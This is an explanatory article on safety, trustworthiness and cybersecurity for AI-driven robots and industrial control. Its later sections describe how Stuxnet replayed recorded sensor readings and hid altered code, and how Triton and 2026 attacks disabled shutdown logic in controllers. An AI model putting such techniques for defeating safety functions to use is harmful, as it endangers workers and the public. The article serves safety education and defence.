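# Trust, cybersecurity and safety as criteria for AI in robots and critical systems

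## Where AI sits in robots and critical systems

Computers control factory robots, trains, chemical plants and waterworks, all of which can injure people when that control goes wrong. For decades engineers wrote explicit rules for this control, but now part of it often comes from a learned component, meaning software whose behaviour results from training on data. An error in such a component, or tampering by an intruder, can cause a robot arm to swing or a valve to open. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of physical harm to people, equipment or the environment. Cybersecurity is the protection of data, software and communications against deliberate misuse, alteration or blocking. Assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that a claim about a system's safety or security is true.

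### Sensing, deciding, acting

An imaginary warehouse robot has a wheeled base with an arm on top. It drives at up to 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, among people who pack orders. It receives jobs and software updates over a network link. A safety scanner near the floor, a conventional device with no machine-learned parts, sweeps a laser across a flat plane and stops the robot when something comes too close.

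The robot works in a loop. Cameras record the aisle and the shelf, and sensors in the joints measure where the arm is. A learned component called a vision-language-action model then uses these data and an instruction in words to compute the robot's next movements. Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *One View, One Action*, write this step as A = π(O, l, s). O stands for the images from all the cameras, l for the instruction ("put the blue box on the cart"), and s for the robot's state, which consists of the position and orientation of its hand and the state of the gripper. The policy π returns A, a chunk of several consecutive movements, each made up of a displacement, a rotation and a command to the gripper. Motor controllers turn those numbers into currents that move the arm, and the cameras record the changed scene.

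The more of a chunk the robot carries out before it takes new images, the older the images that guide its last movements. If the wheels ran on half-second chunks at full speed, the robot would travel 75 centimetres before it took new images.

### Hazards, safety functions and safe states

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. One hazard is the robot driving towards a person who is closer than its stopping distance; the harm might be a broken leg. Risk combines the severity of a harm with its probability, so engineers can lower it by reducing either one, for example by slowing the robot so that collisions are less severe or fencing off its aisle so that they are less likely.

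They can also add a safety function, which is meant to bring about or keep a safe state. In a basic guide to its standard IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2004) gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When someone lifts the cover by 5 millimetres or more, a switch cuts power to the motor and applies a brake, and the blade must stop within one second. A separate requirement sets how reliably the function must do this, depending on whether a failure would bruise a hand or cut it off and on how often people lift the cover.

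Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a safety function working correctly when needed. The IEC gives the example of an electric motor. A sensor that cuts the current before the windings overheat is functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation protects against the same hazard but is not functional safety, because nothing has to operate.

The blade's safe state is to have no power and no motion. *Fault tolerance*, by the safety-equipment manufacturer Pilz, describes this as the usual design of today's safety controls, but warns that a hard stop can create hazards of its own. If the warehouse robot loses all power while holding a heavy box at head height, its arm may sag or its gripper may open. Its safe state is more likely to be one where the wheels are braked and the arm holds still, which needs power. An aircraft in flight has no safe stopped state.

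### How surely a safety function must work

Standards grade the required certainty in safety integrity levels (SILs) from 1 to 4, where a higher level means rarer dangerous failures. Pilz's *IEC 62061*, an explainer on the machinery standard of the same name, shows how an assessor determines the level. The assessor scores severity from 1 (first aid) to 4 (death, or loss of an eye or arm), and adds together three other scores for how often people are exposed, how probable the hazardous event is, and whether a person could avoid the harm.

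In Pilz's worked example, the severity is 3 and the other scores are 4, 5 and 5, which sum to 14 and lead to SIL 3. A pessimistic assessor could give the warehouse robot the same scores. The severity would be 3 for a broken leg, and the 4 would reflect a worker briefly crossing the robot's path a few times a shift. The two 5s would mean that a collision course is very likely and that stepping aside is impossible. The required level depends heavily on such judgements, which are made before anything is measured. An assessor who thinks workers can probably step aside would replace the last 5 with a 1, and the required level would drop.

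For functions that work continuously, the levels correspond to these rates. The right-hand column converts them into years of uninterrupted running.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to one dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 110 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | about 110 to 1,100 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | about 1,100 to 11,000 years |
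| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | about 11,000 to 110,000 years |

The highest safety integrity level (SIL) used for machinery is SIL 3, but railways also use SIL 4. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railway applications, cites the Copenhagen Metro, where the interlocking that keeps trains off conflicting routes is SIL 4 and door management is SIL 3.

A dangerous failure here is one that would stop the protection from working, whether or not anyone is hurt. The rate covers the whole chain from sensor through logic to brake, so a good scanner cannot make up for a poor brake. It also applies to each machine separately. A thousand robots whose stopping functions each fail dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour will together have a dangerous failure about every fourteen months of continuous running. The rates account for faults and mistakes but not attacks. According to IEC's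 guide, the standard does not cover precautions against unauthorised persons.

### Where AI sits in industrial plant

In a plant, the same loop runs on operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical processes. The main device is the programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives valves, motors and switches. Engineers commonly classify this equipment with the Purdue model, which has levels running from the physical process up to office systems. The American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, used the model in joint guidance from 2025 to show where AI fits in OT.

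| Purdue level | Equipment | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, actuators and other field devices | Source of data for training predictive models |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help keep a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line, including operators' screens | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to the operator |
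| 3 | Site-wide supervision and stored process data | Forecasts of maintenance needs, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and AI agents for workflow, analysis of exported plant data, threat detection |

The table's examples include both established and potential uses, so they are a better guide to where AI fits than to how common it is. Predictive models, which estimate a quantity or flag an anomaly, are used at levels 0 to 3, while language models are mostly at levels 4 and 5. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT.

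Robots do not fit this scheme neatly. Developers build vision-language-action models on pretrained vision-language models, and in the warehouse the resulting model runs next to the motors. Software closely related to what the agencies place in the office therefore runs at roughly level 1, with a network link to the ordering system several levels above.

### Three arrangements of AI and safety function

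The amount of proof an AI system needs depends on its relation to the safety function. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, distinguishes three cases: AI controls equipment that a conventional safety function guards, AI forms part of the safety function, or AI only helps people design and develop the safety function. According to BSI, the British standards body, a follow-up specification now being drafted covers the same three cases.

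The warehouse robot is an example of guarded AI. The learned policy steers, and the scanner stops the robot whatever the policy computes. Engineers have to prove that the scanner, whose failure modes they know well, is reliable, and that nothing the policy does can disable or delay the stop. They don't have to prove that the policy itself fails less than once in a million hours. The scanner also has to cover every serious hazard, but its flat laser plane detects legs and misses a head under a descending box. The robot needs some other protection against that hazard, perhaps a runtime monitor, which watches the system in operation and intervenes when a limit is about to be broken.

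ISO/IEC assign usage level D to AI that has no effect on the safety function and level C to AI that has an indirect effect. The robot's policy belongs at level C because, if it keeps steering toward people, the scanner has to intervene more often, and each intervention is another chance for the scanner to fail.

An advisory AI system can become safety-related through the way staff use it. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a model that forecasts how leaking hydrogen spreads, to help operators understand the situation. An independent emergency shutdown with conventional logic performs the safety function, and the designers class the AI as level D. That classification is sound as long as the shutdown protects people regardless of what the operators believe. However, IEC's guide lists decision support tools whose erroneous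 results affect safety as examples of safety-related systems, and the forecast would become such a tool if staff began to consult it before entering the room.

When AI is part of the safety function, for instance when a camera and a learned person-detector replace the scanner, the detector itself must support the SIL. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* observes that AI models typically aim for 80 to 99% accuracy, far short of what the levels require. Accuracy measures errors per decision and a SIL limits dangerous failures per hour, so comparing them requires a rough conversion. A detector that checks one image a second and errs in 1% of them makes 36 errors an hour, while SIL 2 allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours.

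Many of those errors are false alarms, and the detector may find in the next image a person it missed in this one. Four misses in a row would occur once in a hundred million tries if misses were independent, but they are not, because a dark coat that blends into the shelving in one image also blends into it in the next. The case for the detector therefore depends on how its errors cluster, which an accuracy figure does not show. ISO/IEC note that some functional safety standards forbid AI.

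AI raises a milder problem when it is used as a design tool. If a language model drafts the PLC program for an emergency stop, engineers can read, test and reject the program as they would a colleague's draft, and the finished machine contains no AI. The proof of safety then depends on these checks. It is weaker if AI does the checking too, because nothing in the file will alert a reviewer to a hazard that the AI missed.

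### Why learned components strain classical assurance

Classical assurance begins with a specification. IEC's guide requires engineers to determine the functional safety requirements fully before they design the system. They can do this for the blade, where the requirements are 5 millimetres, one second and SIL 2. Nobody can write an equivalent specification in terms of pixels for "recognise a person" that covers workers crouching behind a trolley or carrying a mattress. Developers instead collect examples and use them in place of a specification. ISO/IEC point out that if the data miss an important case, the model is wrong there, and that further training on everyday observations can steer it away from rare but real conditions.

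The IEC acknowledged in 2004 that conventional electronic systems are usually too complex for anyone to test all their possible behaviour. Engineers responded with strict methods for writing software and independent assessment of it. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that this approach does not carry over to machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. A reviewer can read every line of the training code and still not know whether a robot will stop for a crouching worker, because that depends on numerical weights that no one wrote or can read as rules.

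Learned models are also harder to repair. In an ordinary program, an engineer corrects the faulty line and retests whatever depends on it, but retraining a model can change its behaviour anywhere, including in situations the robot used to handle well. Each update therefore makes earlier test results less informative. Robots that share one set of weights share the same mistakes, so a second robot with the same model is not an independent check on the first.

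AI components can also face distribution shift, a difference between the data they were trained on and the data they receive in use. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured its effect on ten vision-language-action models in simulated manipulation tasks, changing one condition at a time. One model, π0, completed 94.2% of the unchanged tasks, 79.6% when the lighting changed, 15.8% when the camera was moved, and 6.6% when the arm started from a different pose.

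In the same experiments, rewording the instructions reduced success comparatively little. This is weak evidence that the models follow instructions well, because one of the best did about as well on one group of tasks when Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry on with the original target. Workers therefore can't rely on such a robot to follow a new order.

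Newer models do better, but the improvement is uneven. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) presents a policy whose success rate falls by less than two percentage points when lighting, backgrounds or sensor noise change, but by 21.3 points when the layout of objects changes. On the same benchmark, Liu and colleagues report 88.4% success from unfamiliar starting poses, against 67.2% for π0.5, a successor to π0. In their trials on a real robot arm, across three tasks with spatial shifts, their method raised success from 28.3% to 58.3%, so it still failed about two times in five.

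These figures measure task completion, not injuries, and many of the failures may be harmless, such as an empty gripper. A safety engineer needs to know what the arm did when it failed, which a success rate does not record. The engineer can narrow the operating domain, the stated conditions in which the system may work, by bolting down the cameras, marking shelf positions on the floor and fixing the arm's starting pose. These measures remove much of the shift, but a pallet truck could reintroduce it by knocking a camera sideways, and the robot might keep driving.

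## What "trustworthy" means for a machine that acts

A packer who has walked past the warehouse robot every day for a month without incident probably trusts it. Trust is a person's or institution's willingness to rely on a system, whether or not they have good grounds to do so. A system is trustworthy if it gives good, checkable grounds for relying on it for a stated use. The packer's month is weak evidence of trustworthiness, because the robot may not have encountered a crouching person in that time. People also refuse to rely on some machines that work well.

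Engineers, standards bodies and AI researchers have each defined trustworthiness in their own way, and their definitions would put different demands on the robot.

### Trust that someone can justify

Engineers of fault-tolerant computers began work on a shared vocabulary in 1980. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines dependability as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted" and finds it essentially equivalent to trustworthiness in its goals. The paper's second definition is that a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. A robot that drops a box once a week can therefore be dependable if the warehouse accepts that rate.

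Dependability has five attributes. The robot must be ready when a job arrives (availability), keep working correctly (reliability), cause no catastrophe for people or the environment (safety), remain free of improper alterations (integrity) and allow repairs and modifications (maintainability). The warehouse's operator would have to decide how much of each the robot needs. Some of them conflict. For example, a robot that brakes whenever a shadow crosses the aisle is somewhat safer but less available.

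The same paper describes a chain from fault to error to failure. A fault, such as a loose camera bracket, can lie dormant for months. When the bracket slips, the robot computes the wrong position for a shelf, which is an error. The error becomes a failure when the arm hits the shelf. To manage this risk, engineers can use a bracket that doesn't loosen, add a second sensor that exposes the wrong position, find the loose bracket at an inspection, or estimate how often brackets slip.

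Avižienis and his co-authors define trust as "accepted dependence", and they measure it by how little the trusting party does to protect itself against the other's failures. If the warehouse removed the safety scanner, it would have no way to tolerate the learned policy's mistakes, so by this measure it would trust the policy more, however nervous its managers were. Such trust can be unthinking or even unwilling. The packers depend on the robot's brakes even if they had no say in buying it.

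### Lists of characteristics

ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary for information technology, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". For a warehouse robot, someone would have to ask the packers, the warehouse company and perhaps its insurer what they expect, and then find objective evidence that the robot meets each expectation. An expectation such as "the robot drives carefully" would first have to be restated as something verifiable, such as "the robot slows to 0.3 metres per second within a metre of a person".

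The word "expectations" weakens the definition. If the packers have come to expect an occasional bruise, a robot that bruises them occasionally meets it. A functional safety engineer would start from the hazard and ask whether the risk is acceptable, regardless of what people are used to.

ISO/IEC name fifteen characteristics as examples, from accountability to usability, and let each sector choose which apply. The definition of safety, one of the fifteen, applies only "under defined conditions", so a manufacturer can't call the robot safe in this sense without stating its operating domain.

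The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has a shorter list. A trustworthy AI system is valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, and fair, with harmful bias managed. Privacy and fairness matter even for a robot that moves boxes. It films people at work all day, and if its cameras recognise a standing packer more reliably than one in a wheelchair, that bias is also a safety hazard.

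The lists differ partly because separate communities wrote them. Flammini, Alcaraz and colleagues compared the vocabularies in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2022) and found many overlaps in substance but few formal ones. Specialists in trustworthy AI came to the subject through ethical dilemmas and legal liability, and they often use "robustness" to cover reliability, safety, security and fault tolerance. Flammini and colleagues found no formal definition of the word in that field, so two contracts could both require a "robust" robot and lead to quite different tests.

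### Sustained safe success

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) defines trustworthiness specifically for robots as "sustained safe success", meaning that a robot reliably completes its intended tasks while the risks stay within acceptable bounds. A robot must meet both conditions. One that never leaves its charging dock harms nobody, but it isn't trustworthy in this sense because it doesn't do its job.

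They propose to measure this with a safe-success rate:

SSR = (trials in which the robot completes the task without an unacceptable violation) / (all trials)

Suppose the robot attempts 1,000 orders and completes 930, but passes dangerously close to a packer in 30 of those. Of the 70 orders it fails, 60 end in a harmless stop and 10 end with a box falling near someone. The usual success rate is 93%, while the safe-success rate is 90%. The second rate is more informative but still incomplete, since it would also be 90% if all 100 remaining orders had ended with a falling box. Under the proposal, evaluators would therefore report safe successes, safe failures, unsafe successes and unsafe failures separately, along with how severe the violations were.

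The framework divides the work of sustained safe success into four layers. The model layer proposes movements and estimates how uncertain they are. The system layer, which includes sensors, motor controllers, brakes and the scanner, carries out authorised movements and contains faults. In the evidence layer, engineers establish which claims about the robot their proofs, tests and records support, then combine claims and evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the robot is safe enough for a stated use. The deployment layer keeps those claims valid after delivery through monitoring, permissions, incident response and update control.

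If a pallet truck knocked a camera sideways, all four would be involved. The model should report higher uncertainty in its perception. The controllers should then slow or stop the robot, and the warehouse's procedures should keep it out of service until someone has realigned the camera. The manufacturer needs evidence beforehand that this sequence works and is fast enough. A better model would improve only the first of the four.

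### Levels T0 to T5

The same proposal grades claims of trustworthiness from T0 to T5. The requirements are cumulative.

| Level | What the claim covers | What separates it from the level below |
|---|---|---|
| T0, none | Nothing; the robot may have done well in demonstrations | – |
| T1, constrained | Narrow, largely predefined behaviour under constant human supervision | Results are reproducible, and independent limits on speed, force and workspace hold whatever the software does |
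| T2, partial | Selected skills, such as grasping a known type of box | Monitors watch the skills, and the robot stops or enters a controlled condition after a deviation it recognises; people must still step in promptly |
| T3, conditional | A complete task, from seeing the box to checking that it arrived, under validated conditions | The robot detects when its assumptions no longer hold and slows down, recovers or asks for help in time |
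| T4, high | Several tasks within a validated operating domain | The robot handles a defined set of foreseeable failures without an immediate human response |
| T5, sustained | The same kind of claim while models, tasks and sites change | An established process decides after each change whether the old evidence still holds |

These levels are a proposal by one group of researchers, not a standard, and nobody can certify a robot to T3. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* describes the hierarchy as non-normative and leaves the numerical thresholds to future standards for each field. Until those exist, two assessors could place the same robot on different levels without either making a mistake.

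The paper's example of T3 is a warehouse robot that picks and places specified types of objects in validated workspaces. T3 is a possible target for the imaginary robot. To reach T4, it would have to put the box down safely, without waiting for a person, even if it lost its planner or network link mid-job.

Assessors judge capability, safety, system assurance, evidence, and governance during deployment. The safety-relevant area with the weakest support sets the highest trust level a robot can receive. This rule separates trustworthiness from intelligence. A robot with a very general model stays at T1 or T2 if its monitoring is poor, while a simple industrial machine thoroughly validated for a narrow job might reach T4. A robot can also drop a level, for example when its evidence expires or an incident remains unresolved.

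T5's position at the top may mislead buyers. The warehouse robot receives software updates from its first week, so change becomes a problem well before anyone can claim T4. At the lower levels, the answer is to restrict the robot after a significant change until new tests support the claim again. T5 describes an organisation that can do this routinely as its robots evolve.

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by a team with a competing framework, rates the T0 to T5 paper as not covering a robot's full life cycle, from research and design to continuous improvement.

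### Five dimensions along a workflow

Another survey from July 2026 divides the subject by quality instead of by level. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, study agentic AI, meaning systems that plan, use tools and carry out sequences of actions towards a goal. They use five dimensions:

- safety and constraint satisfaction
- robustness and reliability
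- transparency and interpretability
- accountability and auditability
- privacy and security

They follow these dimensions through ten stages of an agent's work, from perception and planning through memory updates and action to the audit log. For each dimension they ask what could go wrong, which mechanism guards against it, and what evidence or measurement supports the claim. Applying this method to the robot reveals problems that a test of single movements would miss. If the robot stores the note "aisle 4 is clear" and a packer then sets down a ladder there, the danger comes from the memory stage, and giving such notes an expiry time might reduce it.

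Al-Refai and colleagues rate common agent designs on these dimensions. Most do fairly well on transparency, because they record their intermediate steps, and poorly on safety, because they rely on their surroundings to enforce limits. Designs that treat the reasoning model as untrusted and enforce permissions outside it rate highly on safety, accountability and security. These ratings are qualitative judgements of types of design, not measurements, but they are consistent with the older engineering practice of guarding the robot's policy with a separate scanner.

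The five dimensions do not include task completion, so a robot that mostly stands still could score well. The dimensions emphasise accountability more than the T levels do. The survey calls auditability the "evidentiary backbone" of trustworthiness, since nobody can check a claim about past behaviour without records.

### How trust, safety and security relate

The definitions differ most over a robot that is safe in tests but runs unsigned software. A digital signature is a cryptographic mark that lets a computer check who issued a program and whether anyone has altered it since. Suppose the robot has completed 10,000 test runs without a dangerous approach, but its computer does not check signatures. Nobody has replaced its policy so far, but anyone who gained access to the update link could do so, and the robot would run the replacement.

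Avižienis and colleagues would call the missing check a vulnerability, an internal fault that allows an external one to do harm, even though it has caused no error yet. The robot's specification, which must state the classes of faults it covers, determines whether the robot is dependable. If the specification covers only breakdowns and honest mistakes, the robot counts as dependable. If it includes malicious acts, the robot does not, because its integrity isn't adequately protected, and 10,000 good runs don't change that. Leaving out a relevant class of faults is itself a fault in the specification, so a specification that ignores malicious acts is hard to defend for a machine with a network link.

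The 2004 paper treats safety as one attribute of dependability, but security as a composite of confidentiality, integrity and availability, of which only the last two are also attributes of dependability. Flammini and colleagues are less careful when they write that security can be seen as a sub-area of dependability. An unsigned program threatens integrity, so it counts against both security and dependability, whereas a leaked video of the packers would breach confidentiality without making the robot any less dependable.

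In *Secure Robotics*, Haskard and Herath (2025) propose "secure robotics" as a framework for the area where robotic safety, people's trust in robots and cybersecurity overlap. They count harm from cyberattacks as something safety work must prevent. By that measure, the 10,000 runs cover only part of safety, because none of them included an attack. The framework also covers the trust of the packers, who cannot see whether a program is signed. They judge the robot by how it behaves in the aisle, so their trust would stay high until an intruder used the gap.

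Three separate headings might let a company report excellent safety alongside mediocre security, as though safety did not depend on security. A good framework can prevent this by explaining how the criteria are connected, but a purchasing department using a three-line scorecard may overlook those connections.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, in *AI & Global Governance* (2018), rejects the idea of trusting AI. She defines trust as a relationship between peers in which one believes the other's promises, and she does not consider software a peer. She also argues that no one should need to trust an AI system, because engineers can build it for accountability. Its makers should record who wrote what code, when and why, and which libraries they used. They should also document their tests, monitor the system in use, and be liable for damage unless they can prove they did all this.

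If a robot's software is unsigned, the manufacturer may have a perfect log of the code it shipped and still be unable to show that this code was running when the arm hit someone. Under Bryson's rule, the manufacturer would then struggle to escape liability, which gives it a good reason to add signatures. But liability works through the prospect of later costs, and the packer in the aisle needs a robot that stops in time, so a complete account of trustworthiness must also cover the engineering.

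Part of this dispute is about words. When Bryson denies that anyone can trust a robot, she means trust as belief in a promise, and she would presumably accept that packers depend on the robot's brakes. The more substantial disagreement is over her statement that we can know how likely an AI system is to perform its task, and only that task. Engineers can get close to knowing this for a safety scanner, but they are much further from it for a learned policy whose success rate drops sharply when someone moves a camera.

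The safety claim depends on security, so security can't be just another item on the list, as the unsigned robot shows. The test runs support a safety claim about one program, and that claim applies in the warehouse only if the same program is running there. Security doesn't depend on safety in the same way, since a manufacturer can sign a policy that makes the robot drive into people.

How much the missing signature matters also depends on the design. If the scanner's stop circuit is separate hardware that no update can change, a replaced policy still can't drive the robot into someone's legs. This is the reasoning behind T1, where the claim rests on independent limits instead of the software. The claim would then cover only collisions the scanner can prevent, not a box falling on someone's head.

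### What a claim has to name

The claim "This robot is trustworthy" is too vague to check. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* ties every claim to a system configuration, a task, a physical body, an environment, an arrangement of authority and evidence. For the warehouse robot, a usable claim might be: "With policy version 4.2 and the standard gripper, the robot carries closed boxes of up to 5 kilograms between marked shelves, at up to 1.5 metres per second on dry floors, among trained adults whose supervisor can stop it, as shown by the following tests."

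A claim that a robot is trustworthy applies only to the software version, task and supervision it specifies. Tests of version 4.2 provide little evidence about a retrained version 4.3 until someone repeats the relevant ones. A robot that handles boxes well may be dangerous with a tray of knives. If the claim assumes a supervisor is present, part of it no longer holds once the supervisor goes home.

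The environment can directly affect how a robot moves, even when its software stays the same. A robot that brakes evenly stops in a distance of d = v²/(2a), where v is its initial speed and a its deceleration. At 1.5 metres per second and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, it stops in 0.56 metres, ignoring the delay before the brakes engage. If a wet floor halves the deceleration, it needs 1.13 metres. A test report that leaves out the state of the floor would be useless for deciding whether the robot may work near a loading door in the rain.

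A claim that a machine is trustworthy should include the evidence for it, so that people can tell when the claim no longer applies. Different kinds of evidence support different conclusions. A mathematical proof covers the engineers' model of the robot, and a test campaign covers the situations they tried. A year without accidents may be due to safe behaviour, but it may also be due to light use, cautious staff or luck.

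### Why good components can make an unsafe robot

Suppose one supplier proves that the scanner always detects a leg at 0.8 metres, and another proves that the brakes always deliver their rated force. The integrator sets the protective zone to 0.8 metres, which leaves a comfortable margin on a dry floor. On the wet floor, the robot detects a packer at 0.8 metres, brakes as specified, and hits her at about 0.8 metres per second. No component failed, but the zone relied on an assumption about grip that neither supplier's proof included.

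*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls this problem non-compositionality, meaning that sound components form an untrustworthy system because their assumptions, interfaces or constraints don't fit together. It can also defeat redundancy. If a camera and a depth sensor that seem independent take their timestamps from one faulty clock, both may supply positions that are half a second old, and comparing them won't reveal the error because they agree.

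Meaning can also get lost between components. The instruction "Put the box on the cart" contains nothing about the packer leaning over the cart, and the motor controller that precisely follows the resulting path has no information about why the arm is going there. The controller also can't determine whether the person who gave the order had the right to, so even a perfectly stable one will carry out an intruder's command as smoothly as a supervisor's.

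Researchers do not yet have a general method for deciding when guarantees about components together guarantee the behavior of the system, and the proposal lists this among its open problems. The integrator therefore has to test the assembled robot on the floor where it will work and with the loads it will carry, even when every part is certified.

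## How a cyberattack becomes a physical accident

When a warehouse operator tests a robot on site, the results apply only to the program and settings the robot had that day. An intruder can later change both remotely. To hurt someone this way, the intruder must complete several steps, and the attack can fail at any of them.

### From the network to the motor

The intruder first needs a way in, such as a supplier's maintenance link, a forgotten modem, or a USB stick that an engineer carries between computers. The intruder then targets either a controller or an engineering workstation, the computer engineers use to write programs and load them onto controllers. A workstation is usually more useful to the intruder because it may be used to program every controller on the site.

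With that access, the intruder can change a command (for example, by raising a speed limit), falsify the operators' display so that nobody steps in, or disable a safety function. One of these alone often does little harm, because a dangerous command should trigger the safety function, and a disabled safety function matters only when something else goes wrong. Attackers who want to cause damage therefore combine them.

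Suppose technicians set the protective zone of the warehouse robot's scanner from a laptop in the maintenance office, and an intruder on that laptop cuts the zone from 0.8 metres to 0.3. The scanner still detects every leg and the brakes still work, so a self-test finds no fault. But the robot needs 0.56 metres to stop from full speed on a dry floor, so it now brakes too late and hits a packer at about 1 metre per second. (Someone could also deceive the robot's cameras without entering the network at all.)

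The last step, from a dangerous state to an injury, depends on physics and partly on luck, since someone has to be nearby, such as a packer in the aisle. Causing an injury in a chemical plant also takes knowledge of the process, such as which valve matters and how much pressure a vessel can withstand. Intruders without that knowledge can still stop a plant but will struggle to destroy one on purpose.

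### Stuxnet

The people who wrote Stuxnet had that knowledge. Stuxnet is a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. A Belarusian antivirus company discovered it in 2010. Its target was Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges spun uranium gas at high speed to separate its isotopes. The plant's control network had no internet connection, but the worm could reach it on USB drives. It spread to many computers around the world but did physical damage only where it found Siemens PLCs set up like those at Natanz.

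On a workstation, the worm inserted itself between Siemens's programming software and the programmable logic controller (PLC). It added its own code to the controller but showed engineers the original program when they inspected the controller's code.

Ralph Langner, a German specialist in control systems, reconstructed two attacks in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013). The earlier one raised the gas pressure in centrifuges at Natanz. These centrifuges broke often, so the Iranians had built a protection system that closed off broken machines and vented surplus gas while the rest kept running. The worm ran on this system's controllers. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, replayed them in a loop, and closed valves so that gas could not escape.

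The protection program kept running, but it was working from the recorded readings, so it took no corrective action. Operators saw the same recording on their screens. Natanz had exhaust valves to relieve excess pressure, but according to Langner, they opened in response to electronic pressure readings, which the worm had also falsified, so they stayed shut.

The later attack changed the speed of the rotors. Analysts at the security company Symantec found that the worm raised the drive frequency from a normal 1,064 hertz to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes, and weeks later slowed the rotors almost to a standstill before speeding them up again. Each change forces a rotor through speeds at which it vibrates violently. The screens again showed normal operation.

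The number of centrifuges that broke is uncertain. The Institute for Science and International Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that about 1,000 did, based on how many Iran replaced in late 2009 and early 2010. Iran's president admitted only that a limited number had problems. The plant's staff spent months looking for faulty parts.

### Triton

In 2017 intruders attacked the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The system used separate safety controllers, sold by Schneider Electric under the name Triconex, to shut the process down when a pressure or temperature went out of bounds. Each controller contains three processors that run the same program and vote on the result, so one faulty processor can neither block a shutdown nor cause a false one.

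The intruders entered through the company's office network and reached the workstation that programmed the safety controllers. A Triconex controller has a physical key switch that blocks changes to its program when set to "run", but staff had left the switches set to "program". The intruders could therefore load malicious software, later named Triton, that let them read and rewrite the controllers' memory over the network.

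In June 2017 a safety controller shut down part of the plant. The staff and the manufacturer looked for a fault, found none, and restarted it. In August more controllers tripped, and investigators found the malware. That December, the security firm FireEye reported that the controllers had shut the process down because a check comparing the programs on their redundant processors had failed. FireEye judged that the intruders had caused the shutdown by accident.

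The safety system brought the plant to a safe state twice because the attackers made a mistake. Its designers had meant the check to catch a broken processor, but it also caught the attackers' flawed alteration. If the alteration had been made correctly, the controllers might have gone on running normally while no longer able to respond to a dangerous pressure. The intruders could already have caused that pressure through the plant's ordinary control system, which they had entered earlier. They could also have stopped production without going on to the safety system, so FireEye took their decision to do so as a sign that they wanted to be able to cause physical damage. US prosecutors later charged an employee of a Russian state research institute in an indictment unsealed in 2022.

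The failed investigation in June is as instructive as the malware. Engineers who expect faults look for faults, so they can miss an attack that resembles one.

### Attacks on controllers in 2026

The attacks on Natanz and the Saudi plant each took a capable team and, most likely, years of preparation. Much of the activity that American agencies reported in 2026 was cruder and affected many sites. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint publication of seven agencies first issued on 7 April and updated on 22 July, describes a group affiliated with Iran that had been disrupting PLCs since at least March. The victims included municipalities, waterworks and energy companies.

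The group used the manufacturers' programming software to connect over the internet to poorly configured PLCs. It copied the project files, which hold a controller's program and settings, then altered or deleted parts of the logic and falsified operators' displays. At one victim, the altered file kept the logic that downstream equipment needed but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits. According to the FBI and CISA, the changes also disabled critical shutdown and alarm logic, so systems could enter unsafe conditions without warning to operators. The confirmed results were disrupted operations and financial losses at some victims.

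A wave of attacks on water systems followed in late July. The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency explain in *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) that attackers changed the network addresses and passwords of PLCs, which locked the utilities out. Utilities reported flooding and loss of pressure, and low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. According to CISA (2026), the attacks also led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks* (2026) reports that an intrusion briefly disabled the controls of the city well and treatment plant in Braham, Minnesota. Officials suspected a link to Iran, but a memo to the industry that Nextgov/FCW obtained offered no direct evidence of one.

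These attackers did not need to exploit conventional software flaws, according to *We need to stop confusing compliance with security*, a TechRadar article on an investigation by the security firm Securin. Many of the controllers were attached to cellular modems that contractors had installed, sometimes without documenting them. The FBI warned that if a contractor had used the same setup for several customers, an attacker who got into one utility could get into the others the same way.

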